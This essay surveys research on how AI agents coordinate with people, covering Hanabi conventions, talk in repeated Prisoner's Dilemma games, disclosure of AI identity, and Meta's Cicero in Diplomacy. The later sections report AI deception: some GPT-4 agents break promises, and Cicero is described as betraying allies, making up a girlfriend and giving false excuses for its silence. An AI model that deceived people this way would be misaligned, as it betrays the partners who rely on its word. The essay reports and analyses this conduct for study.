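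Because hints are scarce, good players make each one mean more than its literal content. Agents can learn to do this through self-play, in which they train only with copies of themselves or a fixed set of partners. SPARTA, a 2019 system that also searches ahead, averaged 24.61 points. But the meanings can be arbitrary. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), hinting "blue" tells the partner to play the leftmost card. A new partner would think the hint was about blue cards and might play the wrong one.

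Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to illustrate the problem. Two players score 1 if they both pull the same one of nine identical levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine. Two agents from separate training runs have only a 1 in 9 chance of settling on the same one, so they average 0.11. They would score 0.9 by pulling the tenth lever, which both can pick out without prior agreement.

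Other-play, the method in that paper, trains agents to prefer such choices. During training, it randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game, which in Hanabi are the colours. One agent's blue may be the other's red, so a code that gives each colour its own secret meaning stops working. A rule such as "any colour hint means play your newest card" still works, because it treats all the colours alike. Agents trained with other-play can therefore still use some conventions that a new partner wouldn't know.

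Designers also have to tell the algorithm which labels are interchangeable. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note that finding these symmetries is computationally hard in general. They avoided the problem by training a chain of agents, each learning to respond to the one before it, and got competitive results. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn equivalences that go beyond relabelling.

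Off-belief learning starts by removing conventions. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), a level-1 agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. The hint "blue" then reveals only which cards are blue. The agent still plans ahead as well as it can, so it learns to give hints whose literal content is useful. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 agent and can therefore infer that a partner who points out a card probably wants it played. Higher levels build on this in the same way, so their conventions have a logical starting point instead of an accidental one.

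Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, compared such methods using human-like partners. They trained these partners to imitate players in 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, an online Hanabi platform, then improved the partners' play with reinforcement learning that penalised departures from the human style. Most candidates played 1,000 games with these partners, but the language model, DeepSeek-R1, played only 100. In this test, a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

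| Agent | Average score with human-like partners | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained to partner an imitation of human players | 19.41 | 20 |
| Trained with a varied population of agents | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the players' conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given only the state of the game | 5.43 | 0 |

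The human-like partners averaged 22.76 when they played with copies of themselves. Other-play's median score is much higher than its average because its games usually go well but sometimes score zero. Off-belief learning did best and used no human data, while the agent in second place learned from a small set of published human games.

These partners are only a stand-in for people. They picked the same move as the human player 63% of the time in games they hadn't seen, although several moves are often reasonable. They also represent an unusual community, because players on hanab.live learn a published set of strategies, the H-Group conventions, that casual players don't necessarily know.

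### What people read into a hint

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much players rely on information beyond the literal content of hints. They calculated the chance that each played card would fail, given only that literal content and the cards the player could see. For example, if a card could be any of eight equally likely copies, and three of them would fit on the table, its literal chance of failure is five in eight, or 62.5%. The convention gap is the average literal chance of failure minus the actual failure rate. If the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, the gap should approach zero over many games.

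In games between people, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. In games between people and AI agents, it averaged 16.4 points for the people's plays, but it varied widely between agents. Two of the three agents chose hints by reasoning about what they wanted the person to do, while the third, called Outer, just gave informative hints. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards that had a 38–41% literal chance of failing. With the best agent, 14.4% of people's plays failed, compared with 34.4% with Outer. The original experimenters assigned an agent at random for each game, which supports the interpretation that the agents caused this difference. Two enthusiasts made 53% of the people's plays, but the difference from Outer also held when the researchers compared each person's own games.

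The results suggest that people look for a purpose behind each hint without being asked. This works well when the agent chooses its hints for a purpose, but when it doesn't, people take much the same risks on much weaker evidence.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared the conventions of hanab.live players with those of off-belief agents. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. But on the conventions that people and agents shared, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. The main difference was in indirect hints, where a player gives a hint about one card to get their partner to play another. When people played a card after a colour hint about a different card, the gap was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for level 5 agents, which made such plays much less often.

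Level 5 averaged 24.16 when playing with itself, while the average human game scored 18.52. The agents can coordinate better with each other than people do and still lack part of the language that experienced people use. People learned that language from a written guide, and a developer could likewise publish an agent's conventions so that its partners can study them and object to them.

Removing a convention from a trained team is harder. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped the agents from making one kind of meaningful play, the score hardly fell, partly because the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking each kind separately added up to only 0.77. A developer who tried to remove an unwanted signal by blocking it in one place might find that the agents now conveyed its meaning elsewhere.

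Scores also don't determine whether people like a partner. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues in which people preferred a rule-based Hanabi agent to one trained by reinforcement learning, although the two scored similarly. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes earlier evidence that people judge agents more harshly for moves that waste playable cards or lives. In that project, 94 people each played Hanabi with another person and with two artificial agents, to help validate questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems.

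### Language models at the table

Language models start with human words and have read about human strategies, so one might expect them to avoid private codes. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced people score about 18 to 23 and the best specialised systems score more than 23. The models were from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models would probably score higher.

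Teams that mixed different models scored higher than teams of only the weaker model and lower than teams of only the stronger one. Reinforcement-learning agents, by contrast, often do far worse with an unfamiliar partner than either agent does with the partner it trained with. Two language models have much more in common before the game begins than two such agents do, which may be why they work together better.

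DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games with a copy of itself, far above the 5.43 it scored with human-like partners. The change of partner explains only some of this gap, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points when it lost its last life, while Dizdarević and colleagues gave it zero. In Dizdarević and colleagues' test, telling DeepSeek-R1 its partners' conventions raised its score from 5.43 to 9.91.

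*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in a game where one player hints at a card and the other guesses it, language-model agents coordinated well when they acted through text but not when they acted through code. The models always gave the hint a person would expect when it relied on an exact match, similarity or ruling out the alternatives. Most failures came when the hint had to combine similarity with ruling out the alternatives. In a small version of Hanabi, the text agents scored well below the 7.7 points that reinforcement-learning agents had reached.

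### Signals that people can read

Some researchers now train agents to use human language instead of trying to decode the agents' own signals afterwards. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to describe their observations in words, and to understand such descriptions, while they learned their tasks. These agents outperformed agents that invented their own signals, and they adapted better to new partners. Learning to describe the world also improved their internal representations of it.

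Claims that people can understand an invented language need evidence from human readers. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025) describes a speaker and a listener that learn a language for a rescue task, and concludes that the language is human-understandable. In the simplest setting, the agents saved 65% of survivors, compared with 34% for a baseline. This shows that the listener could use the messages, but people might still not understand them. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) proposes an automatic search for rules that explain learned messages, and notes that researchers have done little work on interpreting them.

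A designer can also fix what a signal is about and let the agent learn only when to send it. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues tested this in *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022). A player tries to collect rewards while avoiding a recurring hazard. A second agent learns to predict the hazard and turns its prediction into a signal for the player. The researchers call this Pavlovian signalling, after Pavlov's experiments on learned responses to cues. The player was another learning agent in one version and a person in virtual reality in the other.

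The signal was quick to learn, and it has an advantage over the prisoners' switch because the person knows that it concerns the hazard and can check it by watching whether the hazard arrives. But when the predicting agent couldn't tell certain moments apart, the resulting timing errors affected people differently from artificial players. An earlier pilot study by Brenneis and colleagues (2021), also in virtual reality, suggested that people's first experiences with a learning agent may influence how far they trust it later, but the study was too small to settle the matter. If the effect is real, it is a problem for agents that keep learning in use, because people would form their opinion of the signal when it is least reliable.

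### Inferring intentions without messages

An agent may not need a signal if it can work out what its partners intend from what they do. *Too Many Cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for this, Bayesian Delegation, and tests it in simulated kitchens. Cooks have to divide up tasks such as chopping and plating, sometimes work together on one task, and keep out of each other's way.

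Each agent assigns a probability to every way of dividing the tasks. After each move, it raises the probability of the divisions under which that move would make sense. Suppose Ana is equally likely to be fetching a tomato or a plate. If she would step left 80% of the time when fetching the tomato and 20% of the time when fetching the plate, one step left raises the probability of the tomato from 50% to 80%. A second step raises it to 94%. The agent can then fetch the plate without talking to her.

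In the kitchens, this method outperformed the alternatives when all the agents used it. It also coordinated with other types of agent without having worked with them before, and its inferences about what the cooks intended resembled those of people watching the same scenes. Since it relies on ordinary purposeful behaviour, its users don't have to learn a code. But it needs a reasonable model of how partners plan, and it will be wrong about the intentions of someone who is confused or has a goal that isn't on its list.

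The method also needs actions to observe, so it would not help on the grant evening. Actions reveal an intention only once someone has begun to carry it out, which may be too late to object. They also reveal little about other things a group may need to know, such as why a colleague distrusts a figure in the budget. When agents can both send messages and act, the same kind of inference can make the messages more useful. For example, an experienced Hanabi player who receives a hint asks why the partner gave that hint and not another.

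## Announcing intentions to people in repeated games

When an agent uses ordinary language, people can understand "I'll cooperate if you do" without learning a code, but they must still decide whether to believe it. They have little reason to believe it in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a repeated game they can respond to a broken promise in later rounds.

### An algorithm that describes its own plan

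In 2018, researchers published S# (pronounced "S sharp"), an algorithm that plays repeated games with people and tells them what it intends to do. They built it from a silent algorithm, S++. Of the 25 algorithms they compared across a wide range of two-player games, S++ was the only one that did well on every measure. But when S++ played four repeated games with people, the pairs reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate reliably either.

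S# starts by working out which compromises a game allows. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The players could both cooperate every round, for 3 each, or take turns defecting, for an average of 2.5 each. S# picks five compromises, some fairer than others, and builds two strategies, called experts, around each. One expert sticks to the compromise whatever happens. The other is a trigger strategy, which punishes a partner who departs from the compromise until the partner no longer gains by it, and then forgives. S# also has three other experts, including one that learns how the partner behaves.

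To choose among the experts, S# keeps an aspiration level, which is the payoff per round that counts as good enough. It picks an expert that could still deliver that payoff, follows it for several rounds, and then adjusts the aspiration level based on the payoff it received. It stays with the same expert as long as the results are good enough.

Since each expert follows a simple plan, S# can put the plan into words. A chart for each expert links events in the game to phrases from a fixed list. When S# follows a trigger strategy, it proposes the compromise and warns that it will punish departures from it. It praises a partner who complies, complains about one who doesn't, announces any punishment, and afterwards says that it forgives the partner. If the partner keeps ignoring its proposals, S# stops sending messages.

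The partner's proposals also affect what S# does. When the partner proposes a plan, S# checks whether the plan would meet its aspiration level. If so, it considers only the experts that fit the plan. It gives less weight to proposals from partners who don't follow through on them, which limits how long someone can exploit it by proposing cooperation and then defecting.

In three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. The final study used an interface that hid whether the partner was a person. Without messages, people rarely established cooperation with each other or with S#. Messages doubled the proportion of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair. Pairs of S# did better still, which the researchers attributed to two differences between S# and people. S# rarely abandoned mutual cooperation once it was established, while many people did and almost always lost by it. S# also usually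 did what it had said it would, because its messages described the plan it was already following, while a sizeable share of people broke some of their promises. The researchers calculated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had matched S# in both respects.

Agreeing on a plan isn't always enough. In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, two people dividing up blocks worked out together that they would do best by taking turns with the more valuable set. In each of the next three rounds, the player who chose first took that set, reasoning that he could get away with it. His partner suggested in a friendly way that retaliation might be a good strategy, and then retaliated, which left both without a valid set that round. After that, they took turns until the end.

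### What a promise has to change

S# is built so that its words match its plans, but a chatbot is not, so its partner needs another reason to believe it. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested whether people cooperate with a chatbot in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs make this reason easy to calculate. In each round, each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 37 and the other gets 0. After every round there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

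Suppose Ana plays this game with an AI agent, and both use a strategy known as grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. If Ana cooperates throughout, she can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. If she defects from the start, she gets 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the four she can expect after it, for a total of 105. She does better by cooperating, and so does the agent, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Writing δ for the chance of another round, the same comparison is

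30/(1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ),

which holds whenever δ is at least 0.35.

Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. If the agent always defects, Ana gets 85 by doing the same and only 68 by using grim trigger, because she loses 17 points in the first round. Suppose she believes the agent uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Compared with always defecting, she gains 45 points by using grim trigger if the agent uses it too and loses 17 if it doesn't, so grim trigger is the better choice when p is above 17/62, or about 27%. Economists call cooperation risk-dominant if it is the better choice even when the partner is equally likely to use either strategy. With these payoffs, that is true once δ reaches about 0.65.

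At 0.8, cooperation is already in both players' interests and not especially risky. The agent's promise only has to make Ana more than 27% confident that it will cooperate. The promise is also self-committing, because an agent that expects Ana to cooperate until it defects does best by keeping its word.

### What one conversation changed

Anwar and Georgalos recruited 234 people at two British university laboratories, and each person played seven of these games. In three versions of the experiment, the partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and participants knew it was an AI. Depending on the version, they could not chat with it, could chat once before each game, or could chat before every round. In the fourth version, participants chatted before every round with another person. The AI had no memory of earlier games, and participants paired with people got a new partner for each game.

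The researchers also estimated which strategies best described the participants' moves. In the table below, "tit-for-tat" means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The "other" strategies punish for exactly two rounds or switch moves after a bad result.

| Partner and chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Other |
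|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 40% | 40% | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| AI, one chat before play | 84% | 2% | 56% | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| AI, chat every round | 85% | 6% | 12% | 0% | 40% | 42% |
| Person, chat every round | 76% | 5% | 28% | 40% | 15% | 12% |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added less than one. The AI cooperated in the first round of about nine in ten games or more in every version, so the first-round difference came from the people. Without chat, 50% to 65% of them cooperated in the first round, depending on the game, compared with 85% to 93% when they could chat every round. Cooperation also rose with experience, but more slowly. Without chat, both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three, still well below the 81% overall with one chat.

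The no-chat sessions took place in Birmingham and the sessions with AI chat in Lancaster, so location could explain some of the 35-point difference. Two similar groups of students are unlikely to differ by that much, though, and location does not affect the comparison between one chat and many.

Chatting before every round did not help people cooperate with GPT-5.2 more than a single chat did. In an earlier experiment between people that used the same payoffs, Dvorak and Fehrler found that chatting every round raised cooperation by 11 points over a single chat. About one move in ten went wrong by chance in that experiment, so the players had misunderstandings to clear up. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that GPT-5.2 defected first so rarely that players had little to repair through conversation. That can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation still broke down in 27% of games with one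 chat and 32% with chat every round. The person defected first in 82% and 95% of these breakdowns, respectively.

### Promises kept and threats dropped

Anwar and Georgalos classified every message and compared it with the next move. When the condition held, speakers who had said they would cooperate if their partner cooperated followed through in 94% of cases with one chat and 98% with chat every round. Threats were less reliable. With chat every round, speakers who had threatened to punish defection did so in only 54 of the 108 cases in which their partner had just defected.

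The paper presents this as a finding about the participants, but its figures combine both speakers, and the AI made most of the statements about rules. GPT-5.2 made about 95% or more of the conditional promises. People made only about 14 threats in all the games where they chatted with the AI every round, so at least 40 of the 54 threats that nobody carried out were the AI's. In some of these cases, the AI may have agreed to start afresh rather than bluffed, because the chat reopened after each defection, before the AI's next move. A threat made in that chat may have been about the next defection.

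People talked to each other quite differently. Their typical message was two words long, and none of their messages contained a threat or a conditional promise. They promised a move in 45% of their messages and cooperated after 85% of those, compared with 78% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet tit-for-tat best described how the largest group of them played, which means that this group retaliated without having announced it would.

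### When talk doesn't help

The GPT-5.2 experiment covers only one set of payoffs, which is a favourable one. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) varied the payoffs with 312 people who played repeated games against each other. A cooperator paid a cost to give the partner a benefit of either 2 or 1.5 times that cost. The computer reversed one move in eight at random, and each player saw the partner's move after any reversal, but not the intended move. In the sessions with messages, each move came with a statement, "I chose A" (cooperate) or "I chose B" (defect), which could be false. After a defection, a player could therefore claim to have chosen A, whether the computer had reversed the move or the player had defected on purpose.

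| Benefit of cooperating | First-round cooperation without messages | First-round cooperation with messages | Messages that matched the intended move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cost | 47% | 60% | 78% |
| 1.5 times the cost | 39% | 28% | 68% |

Messages helped when returns were high. When returns were low, messages lowered cooperation, though the drop was only marginally significant. Nearly all the lies came from players who defected deliberately and then claimed they had meant to cooperate. Among players who appeared to defect but claimed to have cooperated, only 8% were telling the truth when returns were low, compared with 24% when returns were high. Their partners took this into account, responding to such claims by cooperating and saying so 14% of the time when returns were low and 33% when they were high.

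People who defected admitted it about 60% of the time under both sets of payoffs. The messages were less believable when returns were low because more people were defecting and had a reason to hide it.

With high returns, grim trigger was an equilibrium, but always defecting was the better choice against a population split evenly between the two. Talk can therefore help even when cooperation isn't risk-dominant. With low returns, neither grim trigger nor any similarly simple strategy could sustain cooperation unless players could see each other's intentions. Arechar and colleagues conclude that cheap talk promotes cooperation only where people already have a selfish reason to cooperate. Where no such reason exists, an AI agent's announcement of good intentions probably won't do much, and it may make the agent's partners more suspicious.

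### The machine penalty

People often cooperate less with a machine than with a person who behaves the same way, a tendency researchers call the machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2021 study of single-round games in which Karpus and colleagues found that people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. This suggests that reassuring people about an AI's intentions won't always remove the penalty.

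Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested what kind of AI agent might overcome people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. They had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Both players sent two messages before each round. The partners were either people or agents based on GPT-4, which the researchers instructed to be selfish, cooperative, or fair. A fair agent balanced its own interests against the joint interest but slightly favoured its own.

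Only the fair agents got as much cooperation as people did. The selfish agents often broke their promises and did worst. The cooperative agents kept every promise, and participants rated them more trustworthy than people but cooperated with them less than with people. Participants were split on whether others would return a cooperative agent's kindness or exploit the agent.

The fair agents sometimes broke promises, mostly to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing, or with less than their partner. Cooperation was highest with agents that broke a few promises, and Wang and colleagues think such imperfection helps make an agent effective. But the researchers varied the agents' personalities rather than promise-breaking alone, so some other trait of the fair agents may have produced the result. An agent could also protect itself without breaking its word by making a conditional promise, such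 as "I'll cooperate as long as you do." GPT-5.2 mostly made promises of this kind, and people cooperated with it at least as much as with each other.

Anwar and Georgalos had no pairs of people playing without chat, so that result doesn't show that conversation removed a penalty. Their participants might not have penalised the AI in silence either. The 49% who cooperated with it is well above the 26% in Dvorak and Fehrler's games between people, but the errors in those games made cooperation riskier. The experiment does show that a penalty isn't inevitable when an AI can talk and behaves well. Participants cooperated with the AI 8 percentage points more than with a person, a difference of borderline significance that shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

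### What the label alone does

To isolate the effect of knowing that a partner is a machine, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, varied what people were told about their partner and kept the partner's behaviour constant. The 698 participants played at least 50 rounds with a person or with the silent algorithm S++, and about half received false information about which it was.

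Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with people. But they cooperated less when they believed their partner was a bot. Disclosing that S++ was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel its advantage over people. The label made no clear difference in the first round, but by the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a partner they believed was a bot, whatever it had done so far.

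Their distrust also affected the bot's behavior. S++ lowers its aspiration level when it earns less than that level, and a lower level makes it less likely to seek mutual cooperation. The level fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot. The researchers told another 190 people that they would do better by treating the bot as if it were human, but this had no effect.

Labels matter less when people can't treat the AI differently from anyone else. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, first published January 2026) reports an experiment that grouped three people with one bot, labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every member decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.5 and shared it equally among the four. Players saw only the group's total and couldn't chat. Among 236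 participants, the label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens. Contributions depended mainly on what people and their group had given in the previous round.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points and let any two members reach a deal that left out the third. All 2,234 participants were people, but the researchers presented some of them as AI. When a group included both labels, the supposed humans averaged £0.88 per round, while the supposed AIs averaged £0.73, or about 18% less. They were left out of deals slightly more often, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. When players presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap remained in deals that all three accepted, and it didn't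 clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

Some groups were told in the instructions that an AI player was acting on behalf of a person. The gap was £0.148 per round in these groups and £0.160 when the AI was supposedly independent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If real AI delegates are treated the same way, the people who send them will bear the cost.

### Whether to disclose

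These results give a developer a motive to let an agent pass as human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the decision belongs to the people the machine deals with, who might accept some deception in return for better cooperation, much as orchestras audition musicians behind a screen. A machine can't ask permission in each case without revealing what it is, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. Mittelstadt, commenting on the study in Nature Middle East (2019), preferred a right to know that one is dealing with a machine in most situations, or at least wherever material or psychological harm could result.

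Disclosing that a partner is a machine seems to reduce cooperation less than it did in 2019, when the bot had no way to explain itself. Participants who knew the fair agents were machines cooperated with them as much as with people, and GPT-5.2 did at least as well. But neither comparison isolates the effect of disclosure, because each compares an AI with actual people, not with the same AI presented as human. GPT-5.2 was a more dependable partner than the average participant and might have gotten even more cooperation if participants had believed it was human.

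Concealing that an agent is an AI also creates a problem for a group that wants to keep the agent useful. People who think the agent is a human colleague will judge its promises by what they know about colleagues. They won't think to ask who configured it or whether its next version will behave the same way. The bargaining results suggest that the group could instead limit the harm from disclosure by checking what AI delegates receive as well as whether they are included. Checking participation alone would have missed most of the gap in those results.

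### From pairs to groups

Repeated play between two people supports promises because each can punish the other directly. In a group, it is harder to punish one member without hurting the others. With the common pot's 1.5 multiplier, four members who each put in 100 tokens end the round with 150 each. If one puts in nothing, that member ends with 212.5 and the other three with 112.5. If the AI agent then retaliates by also putting in nothing, the free-rider drops to 175, but the two members who still contribute drop to 75, and the agent rises to 175. To those two, the agent's punishment looks exactly like free-riding. When members see only the total, the agent also can't tell who put in nothing.

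This makes conditional promises less useful, but talking has still helped groups of people cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Boczoń and colleagues in which chat before play raised initial cooperation in a four-player dilemma from near zero to almost complete. In another experiment they cite, by Camera and colleagues, structured promises did not raise cooperation among strangers who could observe only group-level results. Free conversation lets people ask questions and agree on a plan, which may partly explain the difference, though the two games also differed in other ways.

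Messages can also restart cooperation that has failed. In *Not just like starting over*, one-way messages from a human leader revived cooperation more than a fresh start or expert advice did. An AI might be able to play that role. Setting a good example without sending messages probably wouldn't be enough, since the bots in the common-pot experiment made little difference whether they gave everything, matched the average or gave nothing. Researchers have started to test AI persuasion in groups, including in a game of shared risk.

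S#, GPT-5.2 and the GPT-4 agents each talked to one person at a time. Those experiments show that an agent can make a credible promise to one person. If it makes conflicting promises to two people, it has to break one of them, and a two-player game cannot represent that situation.

### Trusting a cooperative AI too much

The strategy "always cooperate" best described 40% of participants who could chat with GPT-5.2 every round, compared with 15% of those who chatted with another person. This is only limited evidence that many people stopped guarding against the AI. Someone who always cooperates and someone who would retaliate make the same moves until a defection occurs, and only 16% of rounds with the AI came after one. The difference also falls just short of statistical significance. The drop in tit-for-tat, from 40% of participants with a person to none with the AI, is a firmer result.

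This kind of trust did the participants little harm because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, but with a different agent it could lose them many points. If Ana always cooperates, an agent that defects every round can expect 5 × 37 = 185 points, more than the 150 it would get by cooperating, and she gets nothing. If she plays tit-for-tat, that agent can expect 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total, so it does better to cooperate. Her readiness to retaliate makes the agent's promise self-committing. Without it, she depends entirely on how the developer trained the agent, which may change with the next update.

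Unconditional cooperation is a weakness in the agent as well. People took advantage of GPT-4 agents that always cooperated. S# avoids this by discounting what partners say if they don't keep their word.

No one has yet tested whether people would notice a change in an AI they trust. Anwar and Georgalos propose varying the AI's strategy and asking participants what they expect from it. Researchers could use an agent that makes the same promises as GPT-5.2, keeps them for several games and then starts to defect. This would show how much of the participants' trust was conditional and how many points they lost before withdrawing it.

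## Negotiation in Diplomacy, and whether language models keep promises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each lead a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player can promise the same fleet to two neighbours, but must then break one of the promises. The map has 75 regions, including 34 supply centres, and a player who captures 18 centres wins outright. Most games end without an outright win. In Meta's experiments, players in those games split the score in proportion to the square of the number of centres they held, so ten centres earned four times as much as five.

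The rules of Diplomacy encourage players to negotiate. Each turn, they talk privately in pairs, and then all submit their orders at once. A unit that attacks alone usually fails because equal forces block each other, so it needs support from a second unit, which can belong to another player. For example, England can use a unit in Norway to support a German fleet moving into Sweden. England's promise to do so isn't binding, and Germany learns whether England kept it only when the orders are revealed.

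No agent can serve all seven players in Diplomacy, because only one player can hold each centre. The game is therefore a poor test of whether an agent serves a group, but a better test of whether an agent that would gain from betrayal reports its intentions truthfully, and whether people are right to believe it.

### How Cicero turned plans into messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by a research team at Meta, introduced Cicero, an agent that negotiates in ordinary English. Its language model has 2.7 billion parameters, very few by current standards, and learned from messages in more than 40,000 games on the website webDiplomacy.net.

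An agent that only imitated those players would be easy to cheat. Meta (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In games between people, such messages usually follow a real agreement, so the imitator might leave Paris without ever having agreed to. Cicero avoids this by planning before it writes:

1. It predicts what every player will do, given the board and its conversations, and what the others expect from it.
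2. It refines these predictions repeatedly. Each pass shifts players towards moves that would gain them more, but keeps the predictions close to how people actually play.
3. It settles on an intent, which is one set of moves for itself and one for the person it is writing to. From the moves that person might plausibly make, it picks the one that would help Cicero most.
4. Its language model writes several candidate messages that fit the intent.
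5. Filters discard candidates that make no sense, stray from the intent or would harm Cicero's position.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) explains how the language model learned to follow an intent. Records of old games contain messages and moves, but not what the players intended. The team trained a second model to infer which moves each message was about, and added these inferences to the training data. To keep lies from distorting the second model, the team removed the 5% of turns most likely to be followed by an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn".

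The planner chooses only one set of moves for Cicero, so that its words and actions agree. At any given moment, Cicero has no second plan to offer another neighbour. Its messages are also filtered, and in the league games the filters for nonsense rejected 53% of candidate messages. Some mistakes still got through, and Meta shows an example in which Cicero asks Italy to move to Venice and then contradicts itself.

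According to Meta, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people from August to October 2022. It scored more than double their average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The team didn't tell the players in advance that one of their opponents was an AI, because it wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person and feared that people would treat a known machine differently. In the team's earlier experiments without messages between players, some people had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. The team told all the players afterwards and asked permission before publishing their conversations.

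### Whether Cicero lied

Meta presented Cicero as honest. Its researchers, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, wrote that the best players seldom lie because lying destroys trust. They added that Cicero might change its mind about a move it had discussed, but that it "does not intentionally lie". Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Lewis, one of the researchers, as saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab".

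Park and colleagues disagreed. The essay *we need to talk about cicero* describes how they searched transcripts of Cicero's games and reported several cases of lying and betrayal. They called one case premeditated deception because they thought Cicero had made a commitment it never meant to keep. In another, Cicero went offline and later blamed its absence on a girlfriend.

Whether Meta's reply answers these charges depends on the difference between a lie and a broken commitment. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive, while breaking a commitment takes only an action that differs from the one announced. Suppose Germany agrees to move to Sweden and then attacks England in Norway:

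- If Germany was already planning the attack when it agreed, it lied and also broke a commitment.
- If it meant to go to Sweden but then saw a better opportunity in Norway, it broke a commitment without having lied.
- If it later claims that it typed the wrong order, that is a new lie, and no further commitment is involved.

Cicero kept revising its plan as conversations went on, so it could easily break a commitment that had been sincere. Meta's reply could therefore answer the charge of premeditated deception. The logs could show whether a promise was sincere, because Cicero's intent at the time of each message is a stored set of moves that anyone with access can compare with the promise. But a change of plan can't explain Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend. Its intents covered only moves in the game, so they provided no check on what it wrote about itself, and its language model had learned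 from people who could truthfully mention a girlfriend.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand stories of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including one from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero. He confirms that Cicero's messages generally matched its plans. When it had decided to betray a player, every candidate message was honest about the betrayal, so the filter that protected Cicero's position rejected them all and the player received no message. If Cicero was still working with that player afterwards, it often began the next round of talks by apologising for not having seen their message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it had learned this excuse from people who had gone quiet. Players often accepted it and kept cooperating, at least the first time.

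The victim could be deceived even if every message before the betrayal was sincere. If Cicero promised support and then changed its plan, its ally would keep relying on the promise, because the filter blocked the message that would have corrected it. A player who understood this could have treated silence as a warning, much as employers draw conclusions about applicants who show no certificate. The false excuse made that harder to learn because it gave the silence an innocent explanation.

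### Whether Cicero won by talking

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much Cicero's messages contributed to its results in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero controlled all seven powers. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, these copies wrote freely, wrote only about moves, or sent random messages from old games.

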